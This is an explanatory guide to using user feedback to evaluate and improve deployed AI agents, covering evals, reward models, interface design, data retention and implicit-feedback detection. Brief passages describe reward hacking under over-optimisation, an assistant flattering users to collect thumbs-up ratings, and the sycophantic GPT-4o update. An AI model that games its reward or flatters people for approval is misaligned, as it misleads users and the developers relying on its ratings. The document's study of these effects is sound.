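# Building evaluation into consumer AI products: using user feedback to measure and improve deployed agents

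## How a feedback loop in a consumer AI product works

Consumer AI products are applications, such as chatbots, shopping assistants, writing aids, and coding tools, that let the general public use a generative model. Many of them record how users react, including whether they press a thumbs-down button, type a correction, keep the suggested text, or come back the next day. Developers use these reactions to judge how well the product works and to change it. Engineers call this a feedback loop because users then react to the changed product, and developers collect those reactions too.

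### Agents, deployed models and evaluations

A language model takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model inside software that lets it act, for example by searching a catalogue or editing a file, and then continue based on the results. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, calls the surrounding software the "agent harness" and notes that testing an agent means testing the harness and the model together. A deployed model is one that real users reach through a product.

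An evaluation is a test in which a developer gives the system an input and applies a grading rule to the output. For agents, the grade can depend on whether the rule checks what the agent said or what it did. A flight-booking agent may say that it has booked a flight, but the outcome, as Anthropic uses the term, is whether a reservation exists in the database.

A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks, which developers typically run before release to compare models. Its designers choose the tasks, which can differ from what people do with the product. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) found that classification and question answering, the main tasks in public language datasets, made up about 18 per cent of what OpenAI's customers used its models for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent.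 A benchmark can also fail an agent for a result that is better for the user. Claude Opus 4.5 failed one flight-booking task as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the simulated customer a better result. An evaluation built into a product draws its cases from what users ask and tests the whole agent. It continues indefinitely because both the users and the agent keep changing.

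### One turn of the loop

In an invented example, a user asks the shopping assistant in an online shop's app for waterproof walking boots in size 42, under 120 euros, to arrive before Friday. The assistant searches the catalogue, puts a pair in the basket and reports success, but the boots are only water-repellent.

Suppose a user asks a shopping agent for waterproof boots and it recommends a pair that leaks. If she presses the thumbs-down button, she gives explicit feedback, a deliberate rating of the answer. If she types "no, *waterproof*", she gives implicit feedback, from which developers can infer that the first answer failed. If she doesn't notice the mistake, she may buy the boots and return them when they leak. The return is an outcome signal, a record of whether the agent's work met her need.

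The product logs the reaction along with the context needed to interpret it: the conversation, the searches, the items returned, and the versions of the model and its instructions. A thumbs-down is of little use without this context, because the model may have misread the request or the catalogue may have listed the boots wrongly. The log should also include the agent's internal steps. Melnyk and Dai (2026), in *Driving the Agent Quality Flywheel from Your Coding Agent*, tested a travel-planning agent on simulated users who changed their minds halfway through. In three of the four cases where the agent dropped the change, it had handled the new value correctly inside the system but repeated the old one to the user, so a developer who saw only the chat would have tried to fix the wrong part of the system.

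Next, the reaction becomes a label, which describes the case in a form that a test or training run can use. A reviewer or an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's answers) reads the log and records a label such as "ignored a stated requirement". A cheaper system labels every thumbs-down "bad answer" without reading the log.

If the developers use the label for a test, they save the request with a frozen copy of the catalogue and write a check that the item in the basket is waterproof, size 42, under 120 euros and due to arrive by Thursday. Every later version of the assistant has to pass it. Anthropic recommends turning user-reported failures into test cases and considers 20 to 50 simple tasks from real failures enough to start with. If the developers use the label for training, they combine it with thousands of others to change the model itself.

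Suppose the developers choose the modest repair and instruct the assistant to recheck every requirement before it fills the basket. The new version passes the boots test and all the older ones. The developers then give it to a random 5 per cent of users and compare those users' behaviour over two weeks with everyone else's. If returns fall and nothing else gets worse, they release it to everyone. If the rechecking makes the assistant so slow that people give up, they withdraw it. In both cases, people keep shopping and reacting to the assistant, which gives the developers more feedback.

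The cycle Google publicly describes for its own work has the same structure. Melnyk and Dai divide it into three phases: build and test, ship and monitor, and learn and refine. They add that whatever proposes a fix never grades it, because an optimiser that grades itself learns to game the metric.

### Reward models and reinforcement learning

Training requires a verdict on every answer the model tries, far more verdicts than people supply. Developers therefore train a reward model to predict, as a single number, the verdict a person would give. Ouyang and colleagues had paid labellers rank between four and nine answers to the same request, then fitted the scores so that the difference between two scores gives the probability that a labeller prefers one answer to the other. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores, the probability of preferring A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give a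 probability of 50 per cent, and a one-point lead gives about 73 per cent. The reward models correctly predicted which answer a labeller would prefer 69.6 per cent of the time for labellers whose rankings were not used in training, while labellers agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time. Users of a product seldom rank answers, so a reward model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings usually predicts only "good" or "bad".

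In reinforcement learning, the model answers a request, the reward model scores the answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues did this with 31,000 requests and added a penalty for diverging too far from the starting model. Labellers preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of GPT-3, which has more than a hundred times as many parameters. For the shopping assistant, the reward could be a predicted thumbs-up or a purchase that the customer doesn't return, and training would produce a different assistant depending on which was used.

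### Offline evaluation and A/B tests

An offline evaluation runs a version of the agent on stored cases, without live users. It is quick and harms nobody, and developers can repeat it after every change. They should also run each case several times, because an agent's results vary from run to run. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds on 75 per cent of attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42 per cent of the time. The weakness of offline evaluation is its store of cases. Developers can fill it with simulated conversations, but Melnyk and Dai regard those as a way to get started before real traffic arrives, not as a substitute for it.

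An A/B test randomly assigns users to the old version or the new one and compares what they do. Random assignment lets the developers attribute a difference to the new version rather than to something else, such as a holiday weekend. The test also includes requests that nobody had stored, because it runs on live users. However, it takes time and traffic, and it exposes some people to a version that may be worse. An offline evaluation can show that the assistant now handles the boots request, but only the A/B test can show that shoppers behave differently as a result. Someone still has to decide whether that difference is good for the shoppers.

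### Why a proxy separates from its goal

Every verdict in the loop is a proxy, a quantity that developers measure in place of the one that matters. The shop wants customers to end up with boots that suit them, but it counts thumbs-up ratings. The two go together fairly well as long as nobody optimises for the ratings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) quotes the usual wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This happens because the answer with the highest predicted approval out of a hundred is selected partly for its quality and partly for prediction errors in its favour. Searching harder for high predicted approval turns up more of this error. An assistant that compliments the shopper's taste may collect thumbs-up ratings without finding better boots.

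Gao and colleagues measured the effect using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, who would have cost too much at the necessary scale. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's labels and then optimised against these proxies. The proxy score kept rising, while the true score, given by the large model, rose at first and then fell. When they optimised by drawing many answers and keeping the one the proxy scored highest, the gain in true score followed the formula d(α − βd). Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a statistical measure of how far the optimised model's answers are from the original ones, and α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at d = α/β.

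Simple random error in the proxy would not produce this fall. Gao and colleagues show that with well-behaved noise, the true score would lag behind the proxy but keep growing. So either the noise is not well-behaved, or the optimisation reaches kinds of answers that the proxy systematically gets wrong. Training past the peak is called over-optimisation. It tends to bring out reward hacking, in which the agent raises its reward without doing what the developers meant the reward to measure.

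How far developers can safely optimize against the proxy depends on how much feedback it is based on. According to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the attainable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the divergence from the original model that the developers allow. Developers should therefore let K grow only with the logarithm of M. Collecting more user feedback raises the maximum gain slowly. Taken at face value, the formula implies that ten times the data (100,000 comparisons instead of 10,000) raises it by about 12 per cent. However, both studies used a fixed model in place of people. Its standards stayed the same during the experiment, whereas a user's may shift with the product, so the curves are better evidence of the general pattern than of where the peak lies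 in a live product.

### Users and paid annotators

Developers can also pay annotators to judge responses using written guidelines. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, chose them with a screening test and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Annotators trained this way judge by a common standard and can take the time to check a claim, which a user in a hurry will rarely do. But they don't share the user's purpose. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators, who had not written the requests they judged, may have misread what the writers wanted. In the boots example, an annotator sees a polite answer and a plausible product, while the customer discovers the problem after wearing the boots in the rain.

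Annotation is expensive enough that Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons labelled by one person only. User feedback costs little to collect and arrives with its context, two of the advantages listed by Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, a study by academic researchers and the marketplace eBay. The expense comes afterwards, in sorting it. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, worked with feedback on BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta had opened to the public, and classed about 30 per cent of the participants as adversarial or toxic. They trained reward models on each kind of verdict:

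| Training data | Accuracy at telling good replies from bad |
|---|---|
| 94,428 thumbs from users | 80.7% |
| The same, without users whose votes looked unreliable | 82.0% |
| 22,928 verdicts from paid crowdworkers | 88.8% |
| Crowdworkers and filtered users together | 89.2% |

Rating for rating, the crowdworkers' verdicts look far better than the users'. But the reference labels also came from crowdworkers, so the test measured agreement with annotators, and users would have been marked wrong for relying on knowledge the annotators lacked. The table supports using a modest set of careful labels alongside the users' own, but it doesn't show whether the users or the crowdworkers were right.

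Ouyang and colleagues openly describe whose preferences their labellers' verdicts represent. The labellers were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and they followed instructions written by the researchers. The requests came from OpenAI's customers, some of whom might want a model that keeps people on a platform longer than those people would wish. User feedback instead reflects the preferences of users who choose to give it. Frik and colleagues call it "potentially more representative", and it is hard to claim more without knowing who doesn't respond. *RLHF, 'online' ML systems, and RL going mainstream*, a 2022 post in the Interconnects newsletter, ranks paid feedback above signals from ordinary use in quality but below them in quantity. That ranking is fair for judging whether an answer reads well or follows a policy, but not for judging outcomes that only the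 user later sees.

### From the self-feeding chatbot to commercial products

*Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes an early feedback loop in a self-feeding chatbot. During a conversation, the bot estimated the other person's satisfaction from their replies. If the person seemed satisfied, their reply became a new example for the bot to imitate. If the estimate fell below a threshold, the bot asked, "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" and the answer became a second kind of training data. The developers periodically retrained the bot on everything it had gathered.

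The bot was tested on picking the right reply out of 20 candidates. When it started with 20,000 ordinary training examples, adding 120,000 examples collected from its own conversations raised accuracy from 30.3 to 39.7 per cent. When it started with 131,000, accuracy rose only from 44.7 to 46.3 per cent. Training on 20,000 corrections, which people gave when the bot asked for them, helped about as much as training on 60,000 replies from satisfied partners. Training the bot on its own replies lowered accuracy from 30.3 to 22.7 per cent, even when the training data included only replies that seemed to have satisfied the other person. However, the users were crowdworkers paid to chat, and imitating the human works only where both sides play the same role. A shopping assistant that imitated its customers would ask for products instead of helping people find them.

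In August 2022, Meta put a chatbot on a public website for adults in the United States so that it could be improved with their feedback. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) argued in *BlenderBot 3* that data from crowdworkers does not scale and may not reflect what ordinary users care about. The main risks they saw were that users might not bother to give useful feedback or might try to corrupt the bot. They planned to retrain the model in large batches rather than have it learn live. By the following year, Xu and colleagues had more than 353,000 conversations and 155,000 items of feedback. In trials on a smaller version of the model, adding all the conversations to the training data made almost no difference, and training directly on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings brought no significant gain. The model improved once they used a reward model to label the rest of the bot's replies as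 good or bad. Evaluators rated 94.4 per cent of the retrained bot's replies as good, against 85.3 per cent for its predecessor.

Commercial products have since made the loop routine. Descript, which sells video-editing software, built an evaluation system that replays real users' projects and reports on quality, cost and speed within six hours of a model change. *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (Zhu and Arasanipalai, 2026) describes how signals of user dissatisfaction came to drive that system. Meta and the coding tool Cursor also train on live signals from users. Feedback can do harm at this scale too. According to Frik and colleagues, OpenAI said that a reward signal based partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was one of the causes of the flattering GPT-4o update that it rolled back in April 2025.

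## Asking users for feedback in the interface

Explicit feedback, such as a thumbs-down, depends on interface design as well as on what users think of the agent, because users have to notice the button and understand what it rates. Designers choose the format of the question, where and when it appears, and how much to tell users about where their answers go.

### What each format yields and costs

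A thumbs-up or thumbs-down takes one tap and records only good or bad. For the boots order, a thumbs-down could mean the wrong product, a late delivery date or an irritating tone. Stars offer five levels for the same tap, but the extra levels may not add information. When Frik and colleagues showed people a five-star scale, its scope seemed unclear to them, and one person complained of "too many shades of gray".

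Preset reasons are a short list that opens after the vote, with options such as "Technical problem". They take another tap or two and let developers sort complaints without reading each one, but only into categories they thought of beforehand. Free text can capture other problems, but the user has to type it and someone at the company has to read it. Several eBay users whom Frik and colleagues interviewed expected the company to act on a report more readily if the report had both, the preset for sorting and the text for detail. A 2023 model-training experiment by Xu and others, which Frik and colleagues cite, gives this some support. Xu and others collected good-or-bad verdicts, free text and multiple-choice reasons for failure. Combining all three gave the best results, and feedback on particular modules of the system helped more than feedback on the overall output.

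In a side-by-side comparison, the user sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers usually train reward models on this kind of judgment, and the user doesn't have to decide what counts as good in the abstract. However, the user has to read twice as much, the preferred answer may still be bad, and developers need enough votes to tell a preference from chance. Comparisons are also harder to run with agents, because a shopping agent can show a customer two baskets but shouldn't place two orders.

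Unlike a vote on one answer, a short survey can cover a whole session. Two or three questions are usually enough, such as whether the result was satisfactory and whether the assistant saved time. A survey takes a little more of the user's time than a vote, and the user has to sum up a session that may have gone well in some parts and badly in others.

### How 40 products ask, and what eBay's users made of a new design

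In a study published in October 2026, Frik and colleagues began by inspecting 40 popular products with generative features, including ChatGPT, Claude, Google Gemini, Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus and several of eBay's own features. Eight, including Yelp's AI assistant, had no dedicated feedback mechanism. The researchers compared the other 32 on 16 points, such as where the feedback control was placed and whether users could undo a rating. Almost all asked for negative feedback. They asked for positive feedback less often or in less detail, and few let users rate an image or an entire chat. Many forms were slightly altered versions of general satisfaction surveys or bug reports, with no mention of biased or inaccurate output. The inspection took place in March 2025, so individual products may have changed since.

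Next, 24 eBay employees, including product managers, designers, engineers, lawyers and privacy specialists, assessed the feedback controls of 12 of these products. Each received three products at random, watched recordings of their feedback controls on web and mobile, and scored them on 11 heuristics, which are rules of thumb for usable design such as "the entry point should be obvious". The four-point scale had no midpoint, so evaluators couldn't give a neutral score. Neither dedicated AI tools nor shopping features scored higher overall.

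The researchers then built a prototype and tested it in one-hour video calls with 13 eBay buyers and sellers in the United States. Each participant watched a clip of an eBay AI feature and imagined a problem with it, such as an offensive or inaccurate answer. The participant then used the prototype to report the problem to eBay while thinking aloud.

All the participants noticed thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons below the AI's output. They took longer to notice icons above it, because people read down the screen, and some missed icons laid over an image when the colours blended. Controls were harder to find when they were inside a menu or appeared only when the user hovered a mouse or held down a finger. A bold label made the icons more noticeable. Many participants understood from the words "Give feedback" that the thumbs led to a form, but some who saw no such cue thought they were a simple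 vote. Frik and colleagues advise against labelling the thumbs "Helpful" and "Not helpful", because the labels may discourage people from reporting bias or harm.

Placement did less to clarify what the thumbs referred to. Even with a single generated item on the screen, participants disagreed on whether they were rating that item or the whole feature. When an answer combined text with recommended products, some thought they were rating only the products and others thought they were rating everything. Frik and colleagues suggest a separate, labelled control for each part, but they haven't fully tested this and expect users to attach some feedback to the wrong part anyway. Their evaluators also worried that several controls would confuse users in a different way. A thumbs-down under a good paragraph may therefore be a complaint about the products recommended with it.

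The wording of the preset reasons mattered a good deal. Existing products offered reasons such as "Being lazy" and "overactive refusal", which engineers understand but users may not. Participants thought eight reasons was about right and preferred short labels to full sentences. They found specific complaints, such as "Left out important info", more useful than "Not what I was looking for", which added little to the thumbs-down. Several wanted "Other" at the end. Most didn't realise they could pick more than one reason, and some were still unsure after the designers replaced the buttons with checkboxes.

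Participants had the most trouble with reasons that concerned serious harm. They took "Unsafe" to mean physical danger, and they doubted that they could judge whether something broke copyright or privacy law. Frik and colleagues therefore recommend "Offensive or biased", "Inappropriate or harmful" and "Potential legal, copyright, or privacy issue", where "potential" makes it clear that users needn't be sure. Some participants with a serious or technical problem first looked for customer support or a report option in a menu instead of using the thumbs. A thumbs form may therefore undercount serious harms if it is the only way to report them, and the researchers also recommend a separate "Report a problem" path.

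Feedback controls were often worse in mobile versions than in web versions of the same product. They tended to need more steps, such as a long press and a menu choice before the form opened. Some mobile versions asked only for negative feedback where the website also asked for positive feedback, and some had no feedback control. A difference in thumbs-down rates between phones and computers may therefore reflect differences in the feedback forms.

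Frik and colleagues recommend making everything after the vote optional, because users who think a comment is required may leave without even voting. They also recommend letting users withdraw a vote within five to ten seconds of sending it. Many participants overlooked the "Unsend" link in the prototype, but several could imagine needing it after sending something in anger.

The study gives good evidence about what confuses people, but much weaker evidence about what they would do unprompted. The 13 participants were all eBay users aged 36 to 70, and they reported imaginary problems because a researcher had asked them to. Nobody measured whether the new form attracts more feedback than the old one or helps engineers fix more problems. The evaluators all worked for eBay, which also employed two of the authors, funded the other two and reviewed the manuscript. The outside researchers, however,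 ran and analysed the user tests. A few sessions can reveal problems such as missed icons and misread labels, but the preference for thumbs over stars could easily differ in another product.

### Why people give agents poor feedback

Outside tests, people often give no feedback. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Adobe and Johns Hopkins University, cites a dataset of about a million ChatGPT conversations in which fewer than 4 per cent contained feedback, much of it vague. The study defines feedback as anything a user tells the agent about its last answer, so developers see most of it only if they read the chats.

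The researchers interviewed 16 people for half an hour each. Eleven regularly used chatbots for complex work such as coding or research, and five didn't. Ten of the 16 complained that the agent lost track of the original goal. When that happened, people mostly repeated the request, started a new chat, tried another product or finished the job themselves. One stopped giving feedback after the agent got basic things wrong more than twice. The inexperienced users gave up especially often, and some of them hadn't known they could correct the agent.

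To sort the causes, Sharma and colleagues turned to the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people in conversation expect each other to be relevant, truthful, clear and as informative as the occasion needs. They identified four barriers, one for each expectation, to which both the agent and the user contribute:

| Barrier | The agent's part | The user's part |
|---|---|---|
| Common ground | It drifts from the goal or ignores a stated constraint | Restarts the chat or does the job alone |
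| Verifiability | It makes up facts or sources | Accepts the answer without checking it |
| Communication | It apologises and repeats itself, and doesn't ask what the user meant | Gives vague instructions, because the fault is hard to put into words |
| Informativeness | It leaves things out or makes changes nobody wanted | Writes "try again" with no detail |

The researchers found four barriers probably because they started with four maxims, and 16 interviews can't show how often each barrier stops people. The scheme is still useful for design because it separates problems that need different remedies; for example, a larger comment box won't help someone who can't put the fault into words.

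Sharma and colleagues then built FeedbackGPT, a chat interface that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o and has extra tools. Users can highlight a passage in green or red and comment on it, return to an earlier point in the conversation, reuse saved instructions and compare two versions side by side. They can ask the model how it interpreted their feedback, or have it assess a message before they send it. They can also open a "huddle", in which the model asks short questions until a vague complaint becomes a concrete instruction.

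Twenty people, recruited mainly from technology companies and universities, wrote one text with ChatGPT and another with FeedbackGPT, spending at least 20 minutes on each. The topics drew on personal experience, so the model couldn't do well without the writer's input. The researchers then coded every message in which a writer corrected or guided the model. The average share of these messages that referred to the goal of the text was 32 per cent with ChatGPT and 58 per cent with FeedbackGPT. The share that specified what to change was 66 per cent with ChatGPT and 91 per cent with FeedbackGPT. The share that was clearly worded was 78 and 85 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model made a similar number of mistakes in both conditions, so the gains don't come from writers having more to correct in one of them.

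Average message length rose from 242 to 585 characters, which Sharma and colleagues count as a sign of richer feedback. Length is a weak measure of richness, and some of the increase may be quoted text, because FeedbackGPT attached each highlighted passage to the user's message.

Participants said that FeedbackGPT made it easier to give feedback, but they rated the finished texts almost the same (3.91 out of 5, against 3.87 with ChatGPT) and saw no clear difference in their own productivity. Nine of the 20 felt that they still had to find the right feedback themselves. The aids improved the feedback but took more effort, and the writers noticed no better result. The aids might prove more useful later if developers used the marked passages for training, as Sharma and colleagues propose, but the experiment didn't test this.

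People who volunteered for an hour of writing are also more patient than someone who needs boots by Friday, so few shoppers would open a huddle. Marking the part that is wrong takes much less effort. It would also reduce the confusion that Frik and colleagues observed, because a shopper who marks the boots as wrong is clearly not rating the delivery estimate.

### When to ask

Neither team compared different times to ask for feedback, so the advice here rests more on reasoning than on experiments. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under every answer let users record a complaint right away without interrupting them, but the votes come only from people who choose to give them. A pop-up after every answer would soon annoy users, and they would learn to tap whatever closes it. Frik and colleagues advise developers never to make people give feedback before they can continue.

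Asking about a small random sample of tasks keeps interruptions rare. Suppose the shop asks one question after one in every 50 completed tasks, chosen at random. A customer who completes one task a week would see the question about once a year. The shop would also know how many people it had asked, so it could calculate the share who replied, which it can't do for a button that many users never noticed. Developers can instead have the product ask when it detects signs of a failure, as the self-feeding chatbot did. That finds more failures per question, but they can't estimate the overall failure rate from those cases because the cases weren't chosen at random.

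An agent that works for a long time should usually ask for feedback at the end of the task, because only then is there a result to judge. An assistant that spends 20 minutes comparing boots across several catalogues may take dozens of steps while the customer does something else. If it asked for a rating after each step, the customer would have to stay and would lose the time the agent was meant to save. Customers would also find most of these steps hard to rate, since few people can tell a good catalogue query from a poor one.

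Some tasks already include interruptions that can be used to collect feedback. If the agent needs approval before it pays, a correction at that point serves as both an instruction and feedback, without an extra stop. Users also interrupt the agent themselves. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) advises people to supervise the agent's web browsing closely and to interrupt it if needed. When someone presses "Stop", a single optional question would record the reason.

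Other results appear only after the session has ended. The customer can say at checkout whether the basket looks right, but a question about whether the boots keep water out has to wait until a week or two after delivery.

### What a click sends, and how long the company keeps it

Clicking thumbs-down can send the company much more data than the rating itself. Most of the products that Frik and colleagues examined didn't show users who would see their feedback or what data would go with it. When there was a notice, it usually appeared after the click, and some products had already sent the rating by then. Many of the eBay users expected their complaint to include the AI's answer and the conversation before it. Only two thought of data they hadn't entered, such as their location or purchase history. One disliked sending a session record without knowing how far back it would go.

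The large providers answer that question differently. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, the setting that lets the company train on chats is on by default for personal accounts on the Free, Plus and Pro plans. Users can turn it off, but if they then rate a response thumbs up or down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data unless they opt in, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

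Google makes a similar exception for feedback. When a user has turned off the "Keep activity" setting, Google keeps their chats with the account for 72 hours and doesn't train on them. But if the user submits feedback, Google collects the last 24 hours of chats, including any uploaded files and data from connected apps in them. Trained staff review this material, and Google may use it to develop its models.

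Anthropic trains on consumer chats if the user allows it. It also uses chats that it has flagged for safety review, including some to train models for its safety team. When a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, Anthropic stores the entire conversation, separates it from the user's ID and may use it for training, according to its *Is my data used for model training?*. It keeps feedback data for five years, a period introduced in 2025. By contrast, it normally removes chats that users delete from its systems within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my data?*.

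| Provider | Training on ordinary consumer chats | What feedback sends | How long the company keeps feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | On by default for Free, Plus and Pro | The entire conversation | No period given in the two help articles |
| Google | Possible while "Keep activity" is on | With "Keep activity" off, the last 24 hours of chats and their contents | Up to three years |
| Anthropic | If the user allows it | The entire conversation, without raw content from connected services | Up to five years |

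At OpenAI and Google, a single tap can therefore override a user's earlier refusal, for one conversation or a day's worth. Sending context is fairly justified, since developers can do little with a thumbs-down alone. Most of the eBay participants agreed that a session record could help, but only after a researcher had shown them the notice, and some admitted they would be unlikely to read it in real life.

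Collecting feedback on agents can expose more private data because agents bring in material that the user never typed. If a shopping agent searches someone's email for an old shoe order, private messages may end up in the session. Google's feedback collection includes connected-app data that appears in the chats. Anthropic excludes raw content from connected services but includes text copied into the conversation.

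Under EU and UK data protection law, Google relies mainly on its legitimate interests, rather than users' consent, when it uses Gemini data, including feedback, to improve its models. It relies on consent for particular features, such as the use of voice recordings for the same purpose. Users can object to the processing, but only if they know about it, and they may assume that Google would need their consent.

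### When the law requires monitoring

Some developers have a legal duty to gather evidence after release. Under the EU's AI Act, as Frik and colleagues summarise it, providers of high-risk systems (the companies that put them on the market) must carry out post-market monitoring, which means actively and systematically collecting, documenting and analysing relevant data throughout a system's lifetime. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or serve as safety components in certain regulated products. An assistant that recommends boots normally wouldn't count as high-risk, but one that decides which customers may buy on credit might. These duties aren't yet in force. An amending law has moved them to December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*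 (2026).

Frik and colleagues suggest that feedback controls could supply part of this monitoring, and could serve lower-risk products too. The controls can't supply all of it, because a job applicant rejected by a screening system, for example, never sees the recruiter's interface and can't give feedback there.

### A feedback control for the shopping assistant

The specification below applies these findings to the boots example. The sampling rate and retention period are starting values that the shop would have to adjust, since no experiment supports a particular figure.

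- Two high-contrast thumbs appear directly below each completed result, under the bold label "Share feedback on this basket". They are visible without hovering or long-pressing, and the web and mobile versions are the same.
- Each product in the basket has its own small link, "Not what I asked for". Tapping it opens the same form with that product already selected, so the complaint about the boots doesn't count against the socks.
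- A tap on a thumb records the bare vote and opens a one-page form. The "Send" button is active from the start, and every field is optional.
- After a thumbs-down, the form has the heading "Choose all that apply" and eight reasons: "Ignored something I asked for", "Misleading product details", "Wrong price or delivery date", "Technical problem", "Offensive or biased", "Inappropriate or harmful", "Potential legal, copyright, or privacy issue" and "Other". A thumbs-up opens the same layout with positive reasons.
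- A text box below the reasons asks for any additional comments and is large enough for several lines.
- A separate "Report a problem" option in the menu leads to staff who handle serious complaints, and the thank-you message links to customer service.
- A notice beside "Send" states that the shop will receive this request, the assistant's steps and the products it showed, and names anyone outside the shop who can see them. Other chats and the customer's email stay out. Reviewers can open the conversation only after the customer presses "Send".
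- Permission to train a model on the conversation is a separate box, empty by default. A thumbs-down never changes a choice that the customer made in the settings.
- The customer can withdraw the feedback for ten seconds after sending it. The filled thumb then stays on the screen, and the control accepts no second vote on the same result.
- The shop deletes the conversation after 90 days. If it keeps the case as a test, it first removes the customer's name, address and payment details.
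- The assistant never asks for a rating while it is working. It always offers "Stop" and "Change my request", and it asks for approval before it pays.
- After one completed task in 50, chosen at random, the assistant asks a single question: "Did the basket match what you asked for?" Customers in this sample who buy something receive one more question two weeks after delivery, about whether the product suited them.

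## Reading feedback from what users do and write next

Most customers will never open the shop's feedback form, but they still react to what the assistant does. They retype the request, say thank you, close the app or send the boots back. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) compared explicit and implicit feedback in a coding assistant that Google provides for its own developers. Over nine weeks, 372 developers sent it about 36,000 messages. They clicked the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button about 200 times, or once every 180 messages, while a language model found positive or negative sentiment in about 8 per cent of the messages. Implicit feedback was far more plentiful, but it is easy to misread.

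### What people write after an answer

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, sorted users' messages into five types of feedback, a scheme they took from earlier work by Don-Yehiya and others. For the boots order, the types might look like this:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Rephrasing the request | "I meant boots that keep water out" |
| Pointing out an error | "Those aren't right" |
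| Pointing out an error and correcting it | "These are only water-repellent, look for a waterproof lining" |
| Asking for clarification | "You didn't say when they arrive" |
| Praise | "Perfect, thanks" |

Everything except praise counts as negative, on the assumption that the previous answer fell short. That assumption is often doubtful for questions. A customer who asks whether the boots also come in brown may like them. *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models* (Lin, Neville and colleagues, 2024), a Microsoft study, gives follow-up questions as an example of satisfied behaviour.

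Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the opening request in 109 conversations. They took 75 from LMSYS-Chat-1M, where people were mostly trying out and comparing models, and 34 from WildChat, where people got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their chats. Two researchers labelled the same messages in about half of the conversations. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 on whether it was positive, negative or neither, and 0.60 on the exact type. Even careful readers who can see the whole conversation therefore disagree fairly often about the kind of complaint.

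| User's message | LMSYS: messages with feedback | WildChat: messages with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 (58%) | 30 of 34 (88%) |
| Third | 26 of 32 (81%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 (76%) | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 (96%) | 85 of 86 (99%) |

Negative feedback was common in the later messages and praise was rare. People who have what they want tend to leave, so long conversations are largely those in which something is still wrong. The feedback therefore doesn't show that the models got worse as the conversations went on. Nam and colleagues saw the same pattern at Google, where conversations with negative sentiment lasted about 10 turns, compared with 6 for positive and 4 for neutral ones.

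How much feedback a study finds depends heavily on how it defines feedback. Liu and colleagues found it in most messages, but Nam and colleagues, who counted only positive or negative sentiment, found it in far fewer. The balance between praise and complaint also varies. Google's developers sent about seven negative messages for every positive one. In ChatGPT, positive follow-ups outnumbered negative ones by more than four to one by mid-2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). The tasks explain some of the gap, since technical help also had one of the lowest ratios of positive to negative follow-ups in ChatGPT, but the classifiers differed too. A shop can sensibly compare its complaint rate only with its own earlier rates from the same classifier.

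### What detection errors do to a dashboard

Nobody can label millions of chats by hand, so Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read each conversation and label every user message after the first as feedback or not. On the 109 conversations, it labelled 41.6 per cent of messages correctly (accuracy). Of the messages it flagged as feedback, 61.1 per cent contained feedback (precision), and it flagged 35.9 per cent of all the messages that contained feedback (recall). With the same instructions, the model reached 81.1 per cent accuracy and 100 per cent precision on an easier set of short excerpts, so results on hand-picked excerpts are a poor guide to performance on whole chats.

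Suppose the developers use this detector for a dashboard that shows the share of messages with feedback. Of every 100 messages in the test, 67 contained feedback. The detector flagged 39 messages, 24 correctly and 15 wrongly, and missed 43 that contained feedback. The dashboard would show 39 per cent instead of 67. In general, the displayed count is the true count multiplied by recall and divided by precision, which here is about 0.6 of the true count.

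The dashboard can mislead even developers who only want to know whether the agent is improving, because the detector's error varies with the true share of messages that contain feedback. The detector flagged 35.9 per cent of the messages with feedback but 46.6 per cent of those without it. If p is the true share, the dashboard shows 0.359p + 0.466(1 − p), which falls as p rises. If a better agent cut the true share from 67 to 50 per cent, the dashboard's figure would rise from 39 to 41 per cent.

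A stronger detector, with 80 per cent recall and a 10 per cent false-alarm rate, would flag a share of messages equal to 0.10 + 0.70p, where p is the true share that contain a complaint. The developers could recover p by subtracting 0.10 from the flagged share and dividing by 0.70. Without that correction, the detector would still overstate how common rare problems are. If 5 per cent of messages contained a complaint, it would flag 13.5 per cent, and about seven in ten flagged messages would be false alarms.

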